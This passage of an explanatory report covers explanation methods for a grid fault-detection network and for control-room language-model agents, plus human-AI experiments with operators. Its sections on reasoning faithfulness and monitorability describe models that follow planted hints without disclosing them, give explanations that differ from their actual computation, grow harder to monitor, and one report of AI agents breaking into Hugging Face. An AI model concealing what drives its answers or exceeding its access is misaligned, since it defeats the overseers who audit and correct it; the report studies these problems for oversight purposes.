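0.5 × (temperature − 60) + 0.05 × (current − 400)

and the alarm sounds above 20. With a joint at 90 °C and a current of 600 amperes, the score is 15 + 10 = 25. The alarm would not have sounded at 80 °C, or at 500 amperes. For a neural network, the software has to search for such changes, but anyone can confirm the result by running the model once on the altered snapshot. That makes a counterfactual easier to check than a slope or a share.

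A prediction usually has many possible counterfactuals. Whether 10 °C or 100 amperes is the smaller change depends on how the engineers choose to compare degrees with amperes. Reducing the current would also cool the joint, so a snapshot with 500 amperes and a joint still at 90 °C may never occur. Engineers should therefore restrict the search to combinations of current and temperature that the grid can produce.

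Without that restriction, the search is the same as the search for adversarial inputs. It may find that the alarm would not have gone off if each of the 200 measurements had differed by 0.01. This is true and suggests that the network is fragile, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether to send a crew to the joint.

### Tests of explanation methods

Replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers should change any explanation of what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Some popular methods highlighted much the same parts after the weights were replaced, so those maps could not have shown what the trained network had learned.

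Rudin describes a related failure. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the map for the correct answer will find it convincing.

Methods also contradict one another, which *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) treats as a practical problem for their users. For the joint at 75 °C, a narrow LIME fit gives temperature no effect, and a wide one gives it a positive effect. If the average score over past snapshots is 2, SHAP gives temperature a value of 0 − 2 = −2, which looks like a negative effect. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a majority vote among methods would not reveal the right answer.

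### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem has no general solution for a large group of methods. Feature attribution means giving each input a number for its importance. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- The numbers add up to the difference between the output and the baseline (completeness).
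- If the model is a plain sum of separate functions, each input's number depends only on its own function (linearity).

SHAP has both, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such numbers alone do not reliably show how the output responds when one input changes a little. Suppose two models have temperature as their only input. Both give a score of 40 at 90 °C and an average score of 10 over past data, so SHAP gives temperature 30 in each. Around 90 °C, however, one model's score rises with temperature and the other's falls, and a user can't tell from the 30 which model it came from. The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near a snapshot and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because its outputs far from the snapshot can be chosen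 to produce that attribution. A user who relies on the attribution alone therefore has no guarantee of inferring the behaviour near the snapshot better than by random guessing.

The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to vary freely outside the small range in question, which include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. The comparison data must also include some values outside that range, as they nearly always do. The theorem describes the worst case, so the problem may be less severe in networks trained on real data.

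Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions predict if raising an input will raise the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that input. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on others. On images, no method did clearly better than guessing.

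SHAP divides the gap between a given output and the average output among the model's inputs, and by that standard its values are correct. A defender can argue that it was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input, but people do read its values that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the results. Rudin suggests calling such numbers "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would at least discourage this reading.

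Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about a model, then running it many times to find out. In their example, a model has ten inputs and its output can't change faster than they do. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. A network as small as system B could do these runs in about a fiftieth of a second. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method works for a handful of suspect measurements but not for all 200 at once.

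### Measurements that rise and fall together

Sensor readings are often strongly correlated, which also makes it difficult to rank sensors by their importance to a model. When two temperature sensors always give the same reading, one model may rely on sensor 1 and an equally accurate one on sensor 2. A faithful ranking reflects what each model relies on, so it puts a different sensor first for each. A stable ranking stays the same across equally good models, and a complete ranking always places one sensor above the other. No ranking can have all three properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for any type of model in which equally good versions can disagree in this way. Engineers can avoid the conflict by giving up completeness and reporting the two sensors as one group.

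*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) used SHAP and an EBM on vibration readings from equipment in a dairy plant. The inputs were the vibration along each of three axes and its overall strength. Each axis was closely correlated with the overall strength, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.98, and training spread the credit among them. The overall strength got the largest share, followed by the *z* axis. The study attributes the *z* axis's rank to the way the sensor was mounted, so a technician who turned the sensor could change the explanation without changing the machine. The study also warns that SHAP can't show whether the model would do worse without an input. To find that out, engineers have to remove the input, retrain the model and test it again.

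Grid operators are likely to face the same difficulty in explaining forecasts whose inputs rise and fall together. Tirupati and Fu (2025), in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, describe ERCOT's plans to explain its forecasts for large flexible customers in terms of weather, time of day, day of the week, electricity price and stress on the grid. They expect this to make the forecasts more accurate and the grid more reliable, but give no measurements yet. Temperature, price and grid stress tend to rise together on a hot weekday afternoon, so an explanation that attributes a forecast to price alone may be no better founded than one that attributes it to temperature.

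### Checking faithfulness before relying on a method

The company should test an explanation method much as it tests the model, with pass marks it sets beforehand. It first has to write down the question the explanation must answer. Engineers can check an answer to "Which measurements, if they had been normal, would have prevented this alarm?" against the network, whereas "Why did the alarm sound?" is too vague to check.

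The easiest way to test an explanation method is to repeat it. Engineers run the method 20 times on the same snapshot with different random seeds and compare the five measurements it ranks highest. If the list keeps changing, they increase the number of samples until it settles, and reject the method if it never does. A stable list may still be wrong, so this test can only rule methods out.

Next, for each stored alarm, they replace the five highest-ranked measurements with readings from the same line a day earlier, when it was healthy, and run the network again. They repeat this with five measurements picked at random. If the alarm disappears in 80% of cases with the ranked measurements and 10% with the random ones, the method is identifying inputs that affect the alarm. If the figures are 30% and 25%, it is hardly better than chance. They have to change the readings of correlated sensors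 together, because a single unchanged reading may be enough to sustain the alarm. The altered snapshots also have to remain physically possible.

To find the alarms that need a closer look, the engineers can run SHAP with both fill-in rules, add LIME and a counterfactual search, and pick out the alarms for which the answers differ. They can then vary the disputed measurements directly and see how the network responds. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods that rely on the same impossible snapshots can make the same mistake. Engineers can also repeat Adebayo and colleagues' test by giving the network random weights and checking that the explanations change.

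The most demanding test of an explanation method is to plant a known cause in the training data. Engineers copy the data, choose a measurement unrelated to faults, and label a snapshot as a fault whenever that measurement exceeds a set value. They train a network on the altered data and vary the chosen measurement to confirm that the network uses it. Five measurements picked at random from the 200 would include the chosen one 2.5% of the time. A method that lists five and includes it in 19 of 20 trials, with a different measurement chosen each time, is clearly doing better than chance. Engineers can also add a column of pure noise and check that the method assigns it almost no importance.

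A planted cause is usually simpler than a real fault, which may show up only in a combination of readings. In some trials, the planted cause should therefore be two measurements that are high at once. The company also has to repeat the perturbation test whenever it retrains system B, because the new network may rely on different sensors. If no method passes, the engineers can still vary individual measurements by hand when they investigate an alarm, and the company has a good reason to find out how many faults an EBM would miss.

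## Explaining language models and AI agents

System B turns 200 measurements into one fault score, whereas a language model produces text, including reasons for its recommendations if an operator asks for them. These reasons are easy to read and usually sound sensible, but they may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

### Office work and control rooms

In 2026 the established uses are mostly in office work. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, uses an AI tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants. The tool checks, for example, whether a developer has shown that it controls the proposed site, and flags possible gaps for staff (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Duke Energy also uses AI to speed up parts of the connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power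 onto the grid faster*. Mistakes in this work can delay a power plant but can't disconnect a line.

Control-room uses are mainly pilots and prototypes, such as California's assistant for outage reports and EPRI's program for answering questions about alarms. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed eGridGPT, a system to help operators interpret alarms and decide what to do. It warned that developers first had to deal with hallucination, the production of plausible but false text. The US Energy Department now funds AI tools that support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

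An agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. Suppose the hypothetical transmission company gives its control room an agent that reads alarms, searches the company's procedures, runs power-flow calculations and drafts switching plans. US and Australian cyber agencies advise against relying on language models for safety decisions, so the company doesn't connect the agent to any switches. The agent can still affect operations, because an operator may carry out a plan it drafted.

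### Where an explanation can come from

The easiest explanation to get is the model's stated reasons. If an operator asks why an agent recommended moving load to line 4, the model generates an answer the same way it generates any other text. It can draw on the earlier conversation, but nothing guarantees that its answer matches the calculation behind the recommendation.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can store intermediate results in the text, much as a person does long division on paper. The written reasoning can therefore be part of the calculation, unlike reasons given after the answer. But the network also calculates internally before it produces each word, and those calculations don't appear in the text.

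Customers often can't see a language model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main suppliers provide. OpenAI gives customers summaries and a count of the hidden tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic offers the full text, a summary or nothing, and nothing is the default for some of its models. Google displays the reasoning in one of its developer consoles. Summaries are model-generated, so they may leave out the detail that an investigator needs.

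Engineers can also measure the numbers the network computes as it runs. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the network itself. A company that sends its questions to a supplier's server doesn't have that access.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor favours that answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

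Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly better. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This low rate is a concern because the company's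 agent may find its own earlier recommendation in the shift log, repeat it and give other reasons.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the experiment counted a broader range of statements as acknowledging a hint, and that the supplier may have updated the model. On the same transcripts, a second method of judging raised the overall score from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. If a supplier quotes a faithfulness score, a reviewer needs to know which hints the testers used and how they decided what counted as acknowledging one.

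Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that suggest an acknowledgement. This rougher method found one in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. An operator who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. The company can run this test on its own agent by asking whether line 3 is more heavily loaded than line 4 and then, in a separate conversation, whether line 4 is more heavily loaded than line 3. If the agent answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments is wrong, however convincing it looks.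 The paper found that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can check. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested this idea on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. Their simple hint gave a wrong answer in a label next to the question, while their complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to work out to find the hinted answer.

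They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with the simple hint and 5 with the complex one. With the complex hint, the difference also fell close to zero for most of the other models, though it was 17 points for one. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to work out the complex hint silently or were less likely to follow it once they had written out the steps.

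Models also differ in how much work they can do without writing out the steps. Most needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was at most 12 points less accurate without them. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that a safety argument based on written reasoning has to be made separately for each model. Their results suggest that when the company's agent makes a long comparison of switching plans, it will probably write out steps that an engineer can check. A single sentence in an old outage report is more like the simple hint, and it could change the agent's recommendation without appearing in its reasoning.

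As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They measured it indirectly in two ways: how much a model can solve without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

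Wang and colleagues found that their first measure, of unwritten reasoning, rises as perplexity falls. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity because that generally makes a model more capable. Some changes to a network's design also increase unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

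OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said that a model they already sell is harder to monitor than their earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable, and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor, though still legible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

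The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three.

Written reasoning is still useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described this kind of oversight as an opportunity, but a fragile one.

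Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the question down into five conditions, which a utility could put to a supplier:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read the reasoning.
- It matches what the model computed.
- The monitoring system catches harmful behaviour.
- Reading the reasoning catches more than watching the actions alone.

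Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes evidence on all five, but that each of the five has been reported on by at least one of them. Most of this evidence comes from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

### Measuring a model's internal activity

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. A single number usually means nothing on its own, as with system B's weights. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a very large set. Some of these patterns, called features, correspond to an idea that a person can recognise, such as a place or a number that ends in 5.

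Circuit tracing works out how features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with the more readable second network, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer. To check the diagram, they suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

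In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the sum had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation did not match the computation they had traced. The explanation described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

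With this method, the Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only some of the model's calculation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. If the company's agent made 20 recommendations a day and each took three hours to trace, the work would occupy seven or eight specialists full time. The agent's prompts would also be far longer, because they would include whole procedures and lists of alarms.

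A probe, a small model that predicts one property from the large model's internal numbers, takes fewer resources but answers a narrower question. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used probes to distinguish real problem-solving from justification after the fact. To produce examples of problem-solving, the researchers asked a model to solve a problem step by step. To produce examples of justification, they gave it the correct answer and asked for convincing steps leading to it. They then removed these instructions, fed the question and the reasoning back into the model, and recorded its internal numbers at the end of the text. They condensed these into 50 quantities and fitted a formula that gives the probability that the reasoning belongs to each group.

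A model has many layers, and if a probe is tried on each one, the best may look good by luck. To account for this, the paper's researchers repeated the analysis 200 times with the labels shuffled, which shows how well the best probe would do if there were nothing to find. They also built a more realistic set of examples, in which a casual hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Overall, they found that metrics for detecting unfaithful reasoning fail in the cases where models are wrong, which matter most to an accident investigator. Even a reliable probe would only warn the investigator that the stated reasons were probably not the real ones, and would not identify the real reasons.

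### Recording what an agent did

The company can still record what went into the agent, what it did and who approved the result. Wilden reports that AI outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use by utilities. A useful record of one recommendation might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The operator's request and 14 alarms, received at 16:02:10 |
| Model | Exact version, settings and standing instructions |
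| Sources | Switching procedure 12, revision 6, full text |
| Tool calls | Power-flow calculation, with its inputs and its result: line 4 would carry 360 megawatts |
| Output | "Move load to line 4", with the written reasoning or its summary, displayed at 16:03:14 |
| Approval | Name of the operator, who approved the plan at 16:03:25 |

The software around the model should write this log, because the model's own account of which tools it used can be wrong. The agent should not have permission to change the entries. The log should also contain copies of the documents rather than links, since someone may update a procedure the next day. If each recommendation takes up 200 kilobytes and the agent makes 100 a day, a year's log comes to about 7 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

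The model version is the hardest item to secure, because a supplier may update the model without changing the product name, or withdraw an old version. The company's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and to keep each version available for investigations for a set period.

### Using the log after an incident

Suppose the operator carries out the plan and line 4 overheats. The log shows that the agent used revision 6 of the procedure, which lets the line carry 400 megawatts. Revision 7, which was already in force, lowers the limit to 340 megawatts in hot weather. The investigator can also see that the operator approved the plan 11 seconds after it appeared, and that the power-flow calculation was right, because the meters later showed about 360 megawatts.

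The outdated procedure looks like the cause, but the log alone isn't enough to prove it. The model might have recommended line 4 because an earlier plan in the shift log did, without using the limit. If the written reasoning cites the 400-megawatt limit, that supports the procedure as the cause, but the hint experiments show that the text may leave out other influences on the answer.

The investigator can test the explanation by running the agent again with the stored inputs and replacing only revision 6 with revision 7. The tools have to return their stored results, both to keep everything else the same and to prevent the test from affecting the real grid. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, one repeat of each version is not enough. Suppose the agent recommends line 4 in 90 of 100 runs with revision 6 and in 10 of 100 with revision 7. If these rates are accurate, the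 old procedure made the difference in at least

(90 − 10) ÷ 90 ≈ 89%

of the cases where the agent recommends line 4 after reading revision 6. The investigator can't be certain that the actual incident was one of them. But if the figures were 90 and 85, the outdated procedure would explain very little, and removing it from the agent's files would not prevent another overload.

Some questions stay open whatever the company records. The approval time shows when the operator accepted the plan, but not whether they checked the limit or trusted the agent. The log contains the readings that reached the agent, which may differ from the true state of the grid if a sensor was faulty. It does not include telephone conversations. To answer these questions, the investigator needs interviews, maintenance records and an inspection of the line.

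## Presenting explanations to control-room operators

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the operator who has to act on it. A reviewer needs to distinguish between understanding, trust and correct action. Operators understand the system if they can predict what it will do, and trust it to the extent that they are willing to rely on it. They act correctly if they disconnect the line when a fault is developing and leave it in service when none is. An operator may understand that system B reacts to hot joints, trust it more for that reason, and then disconnect a healthy line because a temperature sensor has failed.

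### How many of system B's alarms are real

Suppose system B detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of assessments where there is no fault. The company's records are too short to establish such a high detection rate, but this example assumes it as a favourable case. For simplicity, each fault counts as one assessment.

| Condition of the line | Assessments a year | Share that raise an alarm | Alarms a year |
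|---|---|---|---|
| Fault developing | 50 | 99% | about 50 |
| No fault | 525,550 | 0.1% | about 526 |

About 9% of the alarms are real (49.5 out of 575). The control room gets about 11 alarms a week, and on average one of them is real. Catching more faults would hardly change this, because a detector that caught all 50 would still raise 526 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01%, a tenth of the current rate.

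Attaching an explanation to each alarm changes neither count. The false alarms get explanations too, drawn from the same 200 measurements and the same network. If a sensor on a cool joint is stuck at 110 °C, a faithful explanation will name that sensor, just as it would if the joint really were at 110 °C.

An explanation can still help the operator find better evidence. Suppose it identifies a joint, and the operator checks that joint with a thermal camera that the network doesn't use as an input. If the camera shows overheating in 95% of real cases and 5% of false alarms, that is 47 real alarms and 26 false ones. About 64% of the alarms with overheating are real, compared with one in 200 of the rest. The explanation saves the operator from searching for the joint, but the improvement from 9% to 64% comes from the camera.

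### Experiments with lay participants

The largest experiments used members of the public. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw how it calculated each price, and others saw only the result. The predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

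Participants who saw the two-input calculation were the best at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than participants who saw the eight-input black box. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than those who could not, possibly because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a short note pointing out the odd layout essentially eliminated the difference.

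Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, and 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When people also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, their accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%.

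This small net effect combined two larger, opposing effects. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to improve results when it was right and worsen them when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved results even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

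Whether an explanation improves decisions overall depends on how often the advice is right. For example, an explanation might raise the share of correct decisions from 90% to 95% when the advice is right, but lower it from 60% to 50% when the advice is wrong.

| How often the advice is right | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (the AI in the review experiments) | 85% | 88% |
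| 9% (system B's alarms) | 63% | 54% |

The same explanation would improve decisions about reviews but worsen decisions about system B's alarms. A supplier's study therefore has to state how often the AI was right, and the company has to recalculate the result for its own mix of real and false alarms.

Experiments with lay participants have other limits. Bansal and colleagues' participants finished the review task in about 13 minutes, earned five cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. A grid operator uses the same system for years while doing other work, and may never learn whether a disconnected line had a fault. The operator also knows the equipment and can telephone a substation. Experience might make explanations more useful or make them unnecessary, and researchers can't tell which without testing experienced people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission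 (NRC) has a research programme that collects data from both novices and people with nuclear expertise, including formerly licensed operators.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, which is not a significant difference.

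Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. In one experiment on bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the company may gain more from keeping its operators good at finding faults than from refining system B's explanations.

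*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. It again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35. But here the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result is more relevant to a control-room language model than to system B.

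The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a factory study, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Workers looked for quality defects with the help of an AI, and some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Those with the heatmap had a median error rate one fifth that of the others, and they followed the AI's correct predictions 98.6% of the time, compared with 93.5%. This is probably because they could check the marked spot for a defect themselves. A list of system B's most influential measurements allows such a check only if it leads the operator to another instrument.

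### Experiments with trained operators

Very few experiments have tested explanations of AI advice on trained operators. The most relevant are small and come from air traffic control, where controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. A simulator recommended a new heading for one of two aircraft on a collision course. The simplest display showed only the heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also added a written reason, including the distance the AI aimed to keep between the aircraft. More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response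 time. If anything, the controllers responded slightly less favourably to more explanation.

Westin and colleagues think that the extra detail made it easier for controllers to compare the AI's target distance with their own preference. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the AI's target typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. A good explanation should make people less willing to accept poor advice, so lower acceptance isn't necessarily a failure. But the study did not assess whether the controllers' changes were improvements.

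In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays on 21 experts and students. One showed only the proposed solution, another added a heatmap of safe and dangerous routes, and the third was a storyboard with alternatives. All the experts preferred the solution-only display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants also warned that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar screen. Students found all three displays more acceptable than the experts did, so a company that tests a display on trainees may overestimate how much its experienced staff will like it.

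*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent study, in which UK controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The controllers could diagnose a mistake once the display showed them which aircraft an agent treated as relevant. One agent treated a plane as a concern when it was catching up with another by only 12 knots, which the controllers thought was "basically nothing". They lost trust in an agent when it repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary, and because the controllers only watched, the study can't show whether the display would have improved their own decisions.

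Evidence from nuclear plants and power grids is even thinner. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scale simulators, but they concern interlocks, controllers and automated procedures rather than learned models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". Its example, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose. A supplier that claims explanations improve grid operators' decisions will probably have to test this itself.

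### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice. Loss of skill means operators gradually become worse at doing the job without the AI. All three can leave signs in the company's records.

| Problem | Signs in the records |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Operators accept wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, approve it faster than anyone could check it, or open no other display first |
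| Under-reliance | Inspections find real faults behind dismissed alarms, or operators silence alarms within seconds |
| Loss of skill | Operators take longer to find faults in drills without the AI, or report fewer faults before the alarm sounds |

Operators are more likely to rely too little on system B than too much. An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 91% of the time, so telling staff to take the alarms more seriously is unlikely to work for long. Over-reliance is more likely with the company's language-model agent, because its plans usually look sensible. In a thesis, Zhang found that lay users were especially prone to over-reliance when decisions were hard and after repeated use. A short trial of a new display may therefore give better results than its second year in service.

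Counts of how often operators acknowledge or silence alarms can mislead. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a chemical-plant simulator study with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, some of whom had an alarm system that filtered out less critical alarms. In a scenario with a flood of alarms, this group made fewer errors than the group without the filter, but acknowledged and silenced more alarms. A supervisor who took frequent silencing as a sign of carelessness would have criticised the better group. The company therefore has to compare operators' response to each alarm with what that alarm turned out to be.

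Even then, if 20 operators share the work equally, each handles only about 29 alarms a year, of which two or three are real. That is too few to tell whether someone has begun to ignore real faults. Loss of skill is even harder to see in ordinary records because the AI does the work. The controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study warned that long-term use could reduce vigilance and skill, but the study did not measure this.

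### What the display should show

An alarm from system B might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Advice | Disconnect line 7: joint 3 may be overheating |
| Confidence | About half of past alarms with this score were real |
| Operating domain | Within tested conditions |
| Evidence | Joint 3 at 96 °C, neighbouring joints at 61 °C, load at 40% of the line's rating |
| Independent check | Thermal camera 3 |
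| Time available | 10 minutes |

The confidence shown to operators has to come from past results, because a fault score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a fault. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their network's confidence figures before showing them. The company can group past alarms by score and count how many in each group were real. For example, 40 of the 75 highest-scoring alarms in a year (53%) might be real, compared with 9 or 10 of the other 500 (about 2%). The control room can then deal with the high-scoring alarms immediately and send the rest to an engineer, who still has to check them promptly because some are real faults.

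The domain status tells operators whether the company has tested the system under the current conditions. If a neighbouring line is out of service and the company never tested that layout, the display should show this and omit the confidence figure, because that figure is based on other conditions.

The evidence shown to operators should be two or three readings in ordinary units, next to a reading from an instrument that the neural network doesn't use, because a second display of the same sensor is not an independent check. If no other instrument can confirm a type of fault, the company can use that gap to decide where to install one.

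Engineers should time the whole check with real operators. If operators need 10 seconds to read the alarm, 20 to find the camera image and 10 to decide, the check fits easily into ten minutes but not into the 3.6 seconds between alarms in a flood. The company has to decide in advance which alarms to hold back during one, and what operators should do with the rest when they have no time to check them.

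Longer explanations, such as a full list of SHAP values, should be available on request and never cover the main diagram of the grid. Hurter and colleagues' participants generally wanted to call up the tools when they needed them. Similarly, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents a step-by-step replay of an air traffic agent's decisions for training and review, but describes that level of detail as an unnecessary burden in routine work.

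### Testing the display and drilling the loss of the AI

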